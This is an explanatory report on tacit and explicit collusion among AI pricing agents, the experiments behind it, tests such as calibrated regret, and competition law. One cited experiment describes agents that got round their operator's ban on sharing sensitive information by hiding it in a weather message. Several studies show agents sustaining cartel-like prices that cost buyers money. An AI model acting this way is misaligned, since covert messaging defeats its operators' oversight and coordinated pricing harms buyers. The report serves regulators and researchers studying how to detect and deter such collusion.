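# Limiting collusion between deployed AI agents: licensing, accountability and operator liability

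## AI agents, the firms behind them, and what collusion is

Collusion occurs when parties who ought to act independently coordinate and jointly gain at others' expense. The classic example is a cartel, in which rival firms secretly fix a price together, and competition law developed largely in response to cartels run by people. Firms now delegate some of the same decisions to AI agents, which are software systems that use an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps with little human supervision. These agents may set prices, bid, order goods or send messages. In experiments, such agents have set supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above the level that independent competition would produce, without being instructed to coordinate. Institutions that could limit this include competition law, liability, licences, record-keeping duties and the rules of online marketplaces. Their designers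 must first settle who is behind an agent and what counts as collusion.

### Agents and the firms behind them

An agent differs from a chatbot in that it acts on the outside world, for instance by buying a ticket on an airline's website. It differs from conventional software in that it can work from an incomplete instruction (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*). These distinctions sort pricing tools fairly well. A script that always goes one cent below the cheapest rival is not an agent, but a system told to maximise profit over the year is one if it compares rivals' prices, tries out some of its own and revises its plan. The boundary is still imprecise, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 30 widely used products, declines to define the term. One of its tests is whether a product can reliably call on outside software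 at least three times without human input. Many of the collusion experiments involve something much narrower, a learning algorithm that only chooses a price or a bid by trial and error.

There is little public evidence of commercial use so far. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small real shop, and Delta Airlines, which announced that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares.

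Agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues note, so any duty or penalty has to fall on a person or firm, and there are usually several candidates. Suppose two sellers, A and B, compete on one marketplace and each leaves its prices to an agent. A and B are the *operators*, who use the agents for their own purposes and set their goals and permissions. A *developer* built each agent product, and a *model provider* supplied the underlying AI model, quite possibly the same one for both. The *marketplace* is the platform where the two agents meet and whose rules they must follow. The *end user* in this case is the buyer who pays the price.

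Other sources use different labels. The EU's AI Act calls the operator the "deployer", but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses that word only for a firm that adapts a model to a particular use, which is closer to a developer. One company can also hold several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot.

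The chain matters because knowledge and control are spread across the firms in it. According to Reed and colleagues, the firm that trains a model knows its limits and known failures, but not how customers will use it. The firm that adapts the model is often smaller and less technically capable. The business that uses the result understands its own market best, but may never hear of defects found earlier in the chain. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to set up their own agents by filling in templates. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of these agents, and its customers have no way to inspect the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once a model is built into a particular agent with particular tools.

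Collusion is especially hard to observe because it arises between agents. A party that could see everything behind A's agent would still know nothing about what is behind B's. The two chains of firms may have only the marketplace and the model provider in common. They are likely to share a model provider, since nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues catalogued rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models.

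### Explicit and tacit collusion

Explicit collusion depends on an agreement or a message between the parties. In a 2016 case of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, two online poster sellers agreed between themselves not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace, then used pricing software to carry out the agreement. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) classes such conduct as unambiguously illegal.

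Tacit collusion requires no agreement or communication. Each party watches the others' moves and responds to them, and the expected responses keep the price high. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a study for the European Commission, warn that the term can mislead lawyers because it describes an outcome that resembles a cartel's but need not involve "collusion" in the legal sense. They suggest that "tacit coordination" might be a better legal term. Whether competition law covers such conduct depends on what courts accept as an agreement. In another form of collusion, the hub-and-spoke arrangement, competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a common supplier (the hub), for example by using a pricing tool that draws on confidential data from each of them.

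Prices are the most familiar object of collusion, but agents can also collude in how they bid. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) simulated a market in which learning agents placed the bids of four power generators. The agents saw their own results and the public electricity prices but not each other's bids, and nobody had told them to collude. In some cases they sustained outcomes above the competitive level and showed behavioural signs of tacit collusion. In others, profits were high without clear signs of collusion, which is a reason not to infer it from a high price alone. When the bidders are buyers, collusion lowers prices instead of raising them. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) uses "tacit collusion" to mean bidding that brings the auction less revenue than competitive bidding would.

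Agents can also work together to get around a rule set by their own operator. The CMA cites an experiment in which AI agents told not to share sensitive information directly learned to hide it in an innocuous message about the weather. If all the agents belong to one operator, that operator is the one harmed, and cartel law gives it no remedy because that law concerns dealings between separate firms.

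### Why repeated dealing keeps prices high

The example of sellers A and B, which uses invented figures, shows how tacit collusion can last without any promise. Each seller earns $1.0M a quarter while both keep their prices high, and $0.6M when they compete. A seller that undercuts the other earns $1.5M in that one quarter, before the rival responds. Buyers together overpay $1.0M in every quarter of high prices. The sellers' joint gain is smaller, at $0.8M, because the higher price also loses them some sales.

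If A and B met only once, A would do better to undercut, and so would B, and they would end up competing. Repetition changes the sum. Suppose that B answers any undercutting by competing for good. Undercutting then brings A an extra $0.5M now and costs it $0.4M in every later quarter. The balance depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the weight that A puts on next quarter's profit. At δ = 0.9, a dollar next quarter counts as 90 cents today and a dollar the quarter after as 81 cents. High prices hold if

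1.0 / (1 − δ) ≥ 1.5 + 0.6δ / (1 − δ)

The left side is the value of high prices for ever; the right side is one very good quarter and then permanent competition. Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (1.5 − 1.0) / (1.5 − 0.6) ≈ 0.56

Keppo and colleagues derive this threshold in general form, also assuming that a single act of undercutting permanently ends the high prices. At δ = 0.9, keeping the price high is worth $10M to A and undercutting is worth $6.9M. At δ = 0.4, the values are about $1.7M and $1.9M, so A gains more by undercutting and the collusion ends.

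An ordinary firm's weight on the future is well above 0.56. If that weight reflects only the interest rate, as Ivaldi and colleagues set it out, A would have to face interest of more than 80 per cent a quarter before undercutting was worthwhile. An AI agent's patience, however, depends partly on how it is configured. Keppo and colleagues set it in their agents' instructions. Two patient agents ended up with prices 22 per cent above the competitive level, while two agents told to care only about the current period priced competitively.

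The threshold also depends on market conditions. If B notices undercutting only half the time, the threshold rises to 0.71 under Keppo and colleagues' formula for imperfect detection. It also rises if B ends the price war sooner. With a price war of two quarters, A needs a weight of about 0.72. With a war of one quarter, no amount of patience is enough, because A gains $0.5M by undercutting and loses at most $0.4M. Adding sellers raises the threshold too. In Ivaldi and colleagues' simplest case, where the products are identical and competition eliminates all profit, two sellers need a weight of 0.5 and three need 0.67.

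Responding quickly to price cuts helps sellers keep prices high because it makes undercutting less profitable. If B's agent responds within a day, and A's extra profit accrues evenly over the quarter, A gains about $5,600 from undercutting before the price war starts, instead of $0.5M. This is one reason to worry about software that reprices constantly, even if no one designed it to collude.

This shows only that high prices *can* last. Permanent competition between A and B is also stable, at any value of δ, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory explains little about how an industry settles on one outcome rather than the other. Experiments are needed to find out whether real agents reach the high price.

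### Rules before, during and after

Some rules apply before deployment, such as a requirement that a firm obtain a licence for its agent, which an authority can make conditional or withdraw. Monitoring and a marketplace's own sanctions, such as suspending an agent, apply during operation. Fines and liability, the legal duty to pay damages or a penalty, follow harm or a breach of the law.

What anyone can know about collusion depends on when they look. An examiner who tests A's agent before launch may never see it deal with B's. A marketplace that watches both agents at work can see them stop undercutting each other, but must then work out whether they are coordinating or responding to something else, such as a rise in costs. A court has the longest record to examine, but by then two years of high prices have cost buyers $8M.

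Most proposals for limiting collusion between AI agents borrow tools that authorities already use on people. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, sort these tools into five groups: sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance.

*Sanctions* are penalties that should make collusion less profitable, on average, than compliance. Each seller in the example earns $0.4M more a quarter by colluding than by competing, so if an authority catches one colluding quarter in ten, the fine must exceed $4M per quarter caught. *Leniency* gives immunity or a reduced penalty to a cartel member that reports the cartel. In 2016, the European Commission fined truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for collusion but gave MAN immunity from a fine of around €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

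*Monitoring* means continually looking for warning signs, and *auditing* means inspecting records in more depth. Electricity regulators, for example, monitor bids for signs that generating companies are holding back capacity together.

*Market design* changes the trading rules so that collusion is harder to sustain. Sealed bids do this because a cartel member can break the agreement without the others seeing it at once. The Commission also did this in container shipping when it had the lines stop announcing non-binding future price rises. For A and B, the marketplace might make rivals' prices harder for an agent to track, the change that raised the threshold from 0.56 to 0.71.

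*Governance* covers the procedures around decisions, such as rotating a regulator's staff or having bidders certify that they have not consulted their competitors.

Idowu and colleagues acknowledge difficulties with this borrowing. Leniency requires a participant who knows there is something to confess, and when agents collude tacitly there may be no such person at A or at B. Sanctions are hard to apply because it is difficult to trace a coordinated outcome to a particular agent, design choice or firm (the attribution problem). Agents are also easy to copy and alter, so if a marketplace bans A's agent but not A itself, A can deploy a slightly modified version the next day.

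## When coordination between agents counts as collusion

Suppose the agents of sellers A and B have stopped undercutting each other. To decide whether this is collusion, the marketplace or a regulator needs a definition it can apply using evidence it can obtain. It can look for a message or an agreement between the sellers, compare their prices and profits with what competition would produce, or examine how each seller's pricing algorithm behaves. These approaches often lead to different conclusions about the same market.

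### A message or an agreement

Looking for a message is the approach closest to existing law. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, observes that claimants who persuade an American court that firms did not act independently almost always have evidence of an overt act of communication. Brambilla (2026), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, explains that EU law similarly requires an "agreement" or a "concerted practice". For A and B, an official would collect emails between the two firms, messages between their agents and the instructions each operator wrote, and look for signs of a shared plan. This definition is attractive because a firm can usually tell in advance whether it is complying.

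A test for collusion that relies on finding messages would miss tacit collusion. Harrington imagines two managers who each buy a learning program to set prices. Neither knows about the other's program or understands their own. Profits dip slightly at first, then prices rise and settle at a higher level, and both managers are pleased. Neither the managers nor their programs exchange messages, so an investigator would have none to find.

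One response would be to treat information that passes through prices as communication. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that such a rule would also catch algorithms that compete. They consider algorithms that learn to use everything past results reveal about which action is most profitable, and prove that for a broad class of them, there are games in which the history of play keeps containing information that some player can profitably use. California and New York passed laws in 2025 meant to suppress this kind of exchange, and Hartline, Wang and Zhang think such laws end up prohibiting learning.

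But the proof shows only that such games exist. Hartline and colleagues cite work in which learning algorithms reach an ordinary competitive equilibrium in some models of price competition. So the theorem is a better argument against a blanket ban than against a rule for a particular market.

### Prices and profits against a benchmark

An official could instead ignore how a price came about and ask only how high it is. Economists often express the answer as a collusion index:

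Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per seller, π_N is the profit under competition and π_M is the profit under a perfect cartel. An index of 0 means competitive profits and an index of 1 means cartel profits. A and B each earn $1.0M per quarter, compared with $0.6M under competition. If they would each earn $1.1M in a perfect cartel, their index is 0.8. Using prices instead of profits in the same formula gives a price index.

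In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) computed two benchmarks, a competitive price of 1.33 and a cartel price of 2.05, for a simulated market with four sellers, each with a cost of 1.00 per unit. These figures are exact because the experiment fixes the demand formula. A regulator would have to estimate demand and costs, and redo the estimate whenever the market changed. With two sellers instead of four, the competitive price in Lee's market rises to about 1.47 and the cartel price falls to about 1.93.

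High prices also have causes other than collusion. Harrington gives the example of a firm that lobbies the government for a minimum price above the competitive level. In Lee's experiment, when OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano ran all four firms, the average price reached 2.62, well above what a cartel would charge. The collusion index was −0.15, because so many buyers had left the market that the sellers earned less than they would have by competing. An official who looked only at prices would suspect a cartel, even though profits alone would suggest fierce competition. The agents' written plans contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay near the rivals' prices. Buyers did slightly worse on average than they would have under a cartel, but the sellers made no joint gain, so this is hard to call collusion.

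### Algorithms that reward and punish

Harrington distinguishes collusion from the high prices it produces. He defines collusion as a scheme of rewards and punishments, such as B responding to any undercutting with permanent competition. It must also be in the rivals' own interest to carry out the punishment. Harrington proposes prohibiting pricing algorithms that contain such a scheme. Officials would then not need a message as evidence, because they can inspect an algorithm in ways that nobody can inspect a manager's mind.

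*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) discusses two inspection methods that Harrington considered. An official could read the source code, but that is expensive and reveals little if the algorithm is a large neural network. The official could instead run the algorithm on simulated market data and watch how it behaves. In a test of A's agent, the data might show B charging the high price for 20 days and then undercutting. If A's agent responds with a price far below the one that would earn A the most, and returns to the high price once B does, that looks like punishment. If it matches B's new price, the official learns little, because a competitor would often do the same.

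Simulated data can cover only a small part of what an agent might encounter in a real market. Hartline, Long and Zhang also warn that a developer could hide collusive behaviour from the test, citing the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a precedent.

### Whether the seller could have done better

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose to examine the seller's results instead of its code. They start from the idea that a seller is not colluding if it responds to the market, including its rivals' current prices, about as profitably as it can. A colluding seller passes up profit in the short run. In the earlier example, A earns $1.0M a quarter at the high price but could have earned $1.5M in one quarter by undercutting B. The $0.5M difference is A's *regret*, which would be zero under competition.

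The version they use, *calibrated regret*, compares the seller's actual profit with what it would have earned under the best rule for switching prices, such as "whenever you charged $20, charge $18". For a seller with unit cost c, over T rounds, it is

R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)], with u_t(p) = (p − c) · x_t(p)

In this formula, p_t is the price the seller charged in round t, and x_t(p) is the quantity it would have sold at price p, given its rivals' prices in that round. The switching rule σ can assign a different replacement to each price.

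A colluding seller can pass a simpler test that compares its profit with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline, Long and Zhang describe two sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 who both charge 0.66, above the competitive level. One of them can recognise buyers who are unwilling to pay more than 0.50, and charges those buyers 0.30. This flexible pricing earns more than any single price would, so the seller passes the simpler test. But it would have earned still more by charging 0.60 every time it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret measures this missed profit.

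To run the test, a regulator needs a log of the seller's prices and sales, and of the probability with which the algorithm chose each price. The regulator cannot observe what the seller would have sold at other prices, so it estimates those sales from the rounds in which the algorithm tried them, giving more weight to prices the algorithm rarely tried. It does not need the seller's exact cost, only a plausible range, from which it uses the cost that makes the seller's regret lowest. It then adds a margin of error to that regret and passes the seller if the total is below a set threshold. The regulator tests each seller separately, so one seller can pass whatever another does.

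The test needs a great deal of data. Hartline, Long and Zhang give a number of rounds that is enough for a reliable result:

T = 2 ln(2k² / α) · (k · p_max / ε)² · (1/q + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, p_max is the highest of them, ε is the tolerated error, 1 − α is the confidence level and q is the lowest probability with which the algorithm tries any price. Suppose there are only five possible prices, the algorithm tries each at least 10 per cent of the time, the tolerated error is a tenth of the highest price and the confidence level is 95 per cent. The formula gives about 4.2 million rounds, which would take an agent that changed its price every minute about eight years. This is a worst-case guarantee, and less data may be enough in practice, but a small seller could not count on that.

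A further difficulty is that many language-model agents stop experimenting with prices. In Lee's markets, about two fifths of the sellers running on Anthropic's model Claude never changed their price after round 30. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) no longer requires an algorithm to try every price, but it assumes the worst about prices the data do not cover. An agent that has tried almost no other prices would still find it hard to show that its price was the best one.

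A seller can also pass the test by appearing to have higher costs than it does. The 2025 paper shows this with simulated learning algorithms that priced above the competitive level. The auditors' estimate of regret was high when they knew the cost fairly precisely and low when they allowed a range of possible costs extending far above the true one. In Lee's market, the cartel price of 2.05 would be competitive for sellers whose unit cost was about 1.75 instead of 1.00. A regulator who could not rule out the higher cost would have to pass them.

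The test can also make the opposite error and fail a seller that is merely bad at pricing. Hartline, Long and Zhang accept this, arguing that good algorithms that pass the test already exist, so it is fair to require firms to use them. That is a reasonable basis for a rule about which algorithms firms may use, such as a licence condition, but a weaker one for finding that a particular firm colluded.

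### What pricing agents do without messages

Much of the experimental work follows Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020). They used Q-learning, in which an algorithm estimates by trial and error the reward from each action in each situation. Two such algorithms, instructed only to maximise their own profits, competed in a simulated market for similar products. As Lee recounts, the algorithms learned to charge prices above the competitive level, to punish a price cut and then to return to the high price, which is the behaviour Harrington's definition describes.

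Later researchers disputed this interpretation. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined the same algorithm and concluded that the simulations did not show it systematically learning collusive strategies. Abada and Lambin (2023) showed that prices can look collusive simply because the algorithms have explored too little.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the Q-learning algorithms with language models. According to Lee, two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in the same kind of market. They had instructions to maximise long-run profit, and their memory consisted of recent results and short notes to themselves. Without communicating, they soon reached prices above the competitive level. Small, seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went, but Keppo and colleagues add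 that prices stayed above the competitive level under each wording compared. The agents often expressed concern about price wars in their notes. This suggests a motive, but a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of how it arrived at a price.

Agents' sensitivity to wording matters for any definition of collusion that relies on the operator's instructions. Two operators could both write "maximise long-run profit" with no thought of coordination, and the rest of their instructions could still affect how far prices rise. Wording can also help, as Keppo and colleagues report that agents running on GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion.

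Lee's own experiment went further by varying which models competed. Four firms set prices for 200 rounds, with a record of prices from the previous 20 rounds. They could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention rivals' strategies. The models were the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning set to the minimum. Lee ran every combination 20 times and measured the last 50 rounds. A market counted as settled if prices changed in at most five of those rounds. The table shows eight of the eleven combinations.

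| Models running the four firms | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

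Several of these markets came close to a cartel under the outcome definition, but none colluded under the message definition. The result under Harrington's definition is less obvious, because the agents with the highest profits rarely retaliated once prices had settled. When a rival undercut them in the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude agents each lowered their own price in the next round about half the time. After round 30, Gemini agents did so only 22 per cent of the time and Claude agents only 18 per cent. An official who tested these agents for punishment could therefore get different results depending on how long a price history the test supplied.

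These sellers would probably fail the regret test, because when all four charge the cartel price, one that drops its price to 1.50 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 in that round. Sellers that neither take this profit nor punish others for taking it may be passive rather than collusive, at least in Harrington's sense, but the result for buyers is much the same.

### More sellers and different models

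If similar agents coordinate easily, having more sellers and more varied agents should make collusion harder. Keppo and colleagues tested this with agents running on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two patient agents raised prices 22 per cent above the competitive level, three raised them 36 per cent, four 11 per cent and five only 3 per cent. The larger markup with three agents does not necessarily mean that they coordinated better than two. The competitive price is normally lower with three sellers than with two, so the same price is a larger percentage above it.

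The effect of the number of sellers also appears to depend on the model. Lee's four DeepSeek agents ended up pricing about 13 per cent above the competitive level, close to Keppo and colleagues' figure for four agents, although the markets and model versions differed. Four Claude agents ended up pricing about 43 per cent above it. A rule that presumed markets with four or more sellers to be safe would have missed the Claude agents' high prices.

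Pairing different kinds of agents reduced collusion in some cases but not in others. When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient agent with one that cared only about the current period, prices were 10 per cent above the competitive level. When one agent had less access to its rival's past prices, they were 7 per cent above it. A language model paired with a Q-learning algorithm also failed to sustain collusion. Prices were 2 per cent above the competitive level if the algorithm had stopped learning and 8 per cent if it was still adapting. Pairing a larger and a smaller version of the same language model, however, made almost no difference. The larger model tended to lead and the smaller one to follow, and prices were still 21 per cent above the competitive level.

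Using models from different providers does little to prevent collusion either. The average index across all of Lee's mixed markets was 0.31, against 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Institutional AI* (2026), which is mainly about sanctions, found much the same in an experiment with pairs of sellers, where, according to Lee, models from different providers colluded about as much as two copies of one model.

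In Lee's experiment, the particular models in the market mattered more than the number of different ones. Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest average starting price, and pairing it with Claude or DeepSeek produced more collusion than the average of the two models' single-model markets. The collusion index was 0.92 for Gemini and Claude, against an average of 0.76, and 0.73 for Gemini and DeepSeek, against 0.48. Only the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than the single-model average. None of the results for individual pairs remained significant after Lee corrected for testing several combinations, so they are weaker evidence.

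The seller that raised the price profited less than its rival. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. DeepSeek's lower price won more buyers, and its index was 0.87 against Gemini's 0.59. DeepSeek was ahead in 14 of the 20 runs and behind in one. Lee points out that an authority looking for the price leader would find a firm that gained relatively little, while one looking for the main beneficiary would find a follower that never raised its price. The regret test has an advantage here because officials do not have to choose between the two. At those average prices, either seller would have earned more by charging about 1.50, so both would show regret.

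### High prices without threats

Prices can also stay high when neither seller can threaten the other. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) analysed a market in which one seller uses a standard learning algorithm and the other draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution. Quanta Magazine covered the result in October 2025 in *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*.

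In an invented example, A and B sell the same product, which costs them nothing to supply, to a buyer who will pay up to $10 and chooses the cheaper offer. A charges $10 in 60 per cent of rounds and $5 in the rest, at random, whatever B does. By experimenting, B's algorithm finds that a price just under $5 always wins the sale and earns almost $5, while a price just under $10 wins 60 per cent of the time and earns almost $6 on average. B therefore learns to charge nearly $10. A sells only when it charges $5 and earns $2 a round on average. The buyer pays about $8 on average, although competition would push the price close to zero.

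A's prices do not respond to anything B does, so A cannot be threatening B. B is just making the most of the market it faces. A could raise its own profit by spreading its lower prices over a wider range, until both sellers earned about $3.70 a round. The high prices can persist because, as Quanta Magazine reports, the two profits in the researchers' scenario are nearly equal and neither seller can gain by switching to a different algorithm.

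In the version published in 2025, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include such cases. Hartline (2026) disagrees in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, arguing that collusion requires both parties to be complicit and that here only the seller with the fixed distribution is behaving uncompetitively. Consistent with this, B passes the regret test, while A fails because it could have sold in every round by charging slightly less than B.

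Hartline would solve the problem by allowing only algorithms that keep calibrated regret low. If every seller used one, prices would become competitive. But a seller can have high regret without any plan. A shopkeeper who picks prices carelessly and never revises them may look just like A. As Aaron Roth, one of the paper's authors, told Quanta Magazine, being "kind of dumb" has not historically been illegal. Hartline concedes in his note that a regulator may struggle to tell careless sellers from manipulative ones, and concludes that competitive prices require rules against both. That policy is defensible, but it prohibits much more than collusion.

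### Evidence from German petrol stations

Field evidence is scarce. The best-known study, by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), examined petrol stations in Germany. According to Lee's summary, in local markets with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. We would expect this if the increase depended on how the two programs responded to each other. If the software had instead improved pricing generally, or detected a rise in local demand, margins should also have risen when only one station adopted it.

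The study measures only an outcome, and higher margins do not show whether the programs punished price cuts, became passive or did something else. Stations also choose whether to adopt software, so places where both stations use it may differ from places where only one does. Keppo and colleagues suggest the result may mean that coordination requires similar algorithms, but two stations that both use software may not use the same software.

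Software can raise prices in other ways. Brown and MacKay (2023) found that prices rise for all sellers when some can reprice faster than others. This requires only one fast seller, so it fits the German pattern poorly, but it could happen in other markets. The first version of the petrol-station study dates from 2020, before firms had language-model agents to set their prices. The study is evidence that pricing software can weaken competition in a real market, but it offers little evidence of how often today's agents do so.

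### Cooperation that benefits buyers

Competing firms also cooperate in legitimate ways, and their agents will too. Idowu and colleagues describe collusion among AI agents as cooperation "in an undesired manner", but this doesn't specify who must find it undesirable. Firms A and B, for example, may both welcome an arrangement that costs their buyers $1.0M a quarter.

Suppose the agents of A and B arrange to share a delivery van. They have to exchange messages, so an official who treated all communication between rivals as suspicious would object. The sellers' profits may also rise. If the van saves each of them $0.1M a quarter and competition does not immediately force them to pass the saving on to buyers, each earns $0.7M instead of $0.6M. Against the old benchmark, the collusion index rises from 0 to 0.2, even though A and B compete on price as before. The official would have to recalculate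 the benchmark with the lower costs.

A useful test for separating such cases is whether the gain would survive if each seller set its own price. Sharing a van would still save money, but the gain from high prices disappears as soon as one seller starts to compete. The content of the agents' messages matters for the same reason. To share a van, the agents need to exchange addresses and collection times, but not next week's prices or planned sales. If they also agreed on a common delivery charge, they would be fixing part of the price.

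The same distinction applies to shared standards. A common format for orders lets buyers' agents compare offers more easily, which should strengthen competition, but a standard that capped discounts would weaken it. Harrington notes that collusion can also concern quality, service or capacity, so an official cannot clear a standard just because it doesn't mention price.

Specialisation is harder to judge. Lin and colleagues (2024) gave language-model agents control of two firms that sold the same two commodities. The agents chose quantities instead of prices, and each firm could produce one of the commodities more cheaply. Lin and colleagues report that, without any communication, each firm withdrew from the commodity that the other could produce more cheaply. This looks efficient because the lower-cost producer now makes each commodity, but it also leaves each firm with a monopoly.

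A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose the price of each commodity is 100 minus the total quantity, and unit costs are 40 for the more efficient firm and 50 for the other. If both firms sell both commodities and compete on quantity, the price is about 63. If each firm sells only the commodity it produces more cheaply, production costs fall but the price rises to 70. Each firm's total profit increases from about 722 to 900, and buyers lose about 222 on each commodity.

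Each firm could also earn an extra 100 in a single round by selling in the other's market again, so staying out is not its best response. An official who examined only the prices a firm charged would miss this, because the important decision was to stay out of the other market. A regret test for market division would also have to cover decisions not to sell.

### Agents that share a model

Two agents may also behave alike because they run on the same model. In Lee's experiment, Gemini agents opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. They chose these prices before seeing anything their rivals did. If A's and B's agents both launched at $25, it might be only because the two operators had bought from the same model provider.

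Hartline, Long and Zhang argue that no sensible definition of collusion can prohibit correlated prices as such. Hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher during the week, and all charge more on those days. Calibrated regret allows for this because it is based on whether each price was a good response to the market, and does not penalise sellers just because their prices move together.

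An official could test whether a shared model explains the similar prices by giving A's agent the same costs and sales data but no information about B. If the agent still set the same price, the similarity would probably come from the model. If it set a lower price, interaction between the agents would be a more likely explanation.

Agents that start at the same price out of shared habit are not colluding, but their common starting point can lead a market to a high price that none of them later competes away. In four of the 20 markets with only Gemini agents, prices stayed at the opening level of 3.00 throughout the run. The agents' notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each firm was earning less than half of its competitive profit. In most of the other runs, the agents lowered their prices from 3.00 but stopped near the cartel level.

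### From simulated markets to deployed agents

These experiments show that some agents can sustain high prices without messages or instructions to coordinate, but not how common this is among deployed agents, for which public data are still scarce. The CMA reviewed the research in 2026 and found no overall consensus.

The simulated markets are simpler than real ones in ways that could make collusion look either more or less likely than it is. In Lee's experiment, costs and demand stay the same, each firm sells one product, and no new seller can enter when prices are high. Entry would tend to bring prices down. The agents also do not know the demand formula and have only 20 rounds of history, while a real operator could supply years of sales data. Better information might help an agent find a profitable price cut, but it could also help the agent notice and respond to a rival's cut.

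The simulations also leave out operators. A manager whose agent held prices at 3.00 while earning less than half of the competitive profit would probably intervene, but would have little reason to replace an agent that had settled near the cartel price, since its results would look excellent. Over time, operators might therefore keep the agents that collude successfully and discard those that price badly. If so, a sample of models chosen by researchers would understate the problem.

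The choice of models is another limitation. Lee used the cheapest version of each, with minimal reasoning and a single set of instructions, and expects the ranking of models to change as providers release new ones. Two batches of runs, on consecutive days in September 2026, differed greatly in one result. Mixing Gemini and GPT in the same market appeared to reduce collusion in the first batch and increase it in the second. Lee declined to interpret that result and could not rule out that a provider had changed its model overnight.

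## What competition law requires before firms are liable

If the agents of sellers A and B settle on a high price, buyers overpay by $1.0M a quarter. In the United States, the EU and the UK, that harm alone does not make A and B liable. A court must also find that the two firms agreed, or came close enough to agreeing, and that finding depends on how the high price arose.

The CMA uses four scenarios from the legal scholars Ezrachi and Stucke. In the first, people agree on prices and have software carry out the agreement. In the second, rivals use a common tool that pools their confidential data. In the third, a firm deploys an agent that reacts predictably to its rivals. In the fourth, agents learn to coordinate on their own. Courts have little difficulty with agreements between people. They are still working out how to treat shared tools, and they seldom have grounds to act in the third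 and fourth scenarios.

### Agreement and concerted practice

The main US law against cartels, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits every "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains that judges read these words together as requiring an agreement. Claimants must show something like a "meeting of minds". They must also show that the agreement restrained trade unreasonably. Courts judge most agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Price fixing between competitors is illegal *per se*, which means that courts condemn it without this weighing.

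Direct evidence of an agreement is rare, so claimants can rely on circumstantial evidence. Showing that competitors behaved alike is not enough, because each may have been responding to the same market. Claimants also need "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, or signs that the firms exchanged assurances.

A and B illustrate why tacit collusion usually escapes this test. Both have a motive, since each earns $0.4M more a quarter at the high price. Each also passes up an extra $0.5M by not undercutting the other, which looks like a sacrifice. But if A expects B to retaliate, it has its own reason to keep its price high, with or without an agreement. The Third Circuit accepts that in a market with few sellers, motive and apparent sacrifice may show only that the sellers watch each other. A claimant would need some evidence of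 an actual understanding, which purely tacit collusion does not produce.

EU law reaches somewhat further. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Firms must decide independently how to behave on the market, without direct or indirect contact that influences a competitor's conduct. *Algorithmic Pricing and AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, describes the *Eturas* case, which shows that very little contact can be enough. Eturas ran a Lithuanian travel booking platform and sent travel agencies a message about a cap on discounts. Under the *Eturas* test, an authority can establish a concerted practice if the agencies knew of the common system, tacitly assented to it and did not publicly distance themselves. An agency could defend itself by showing that it had objected publicly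 or had systematically departed from the cap.

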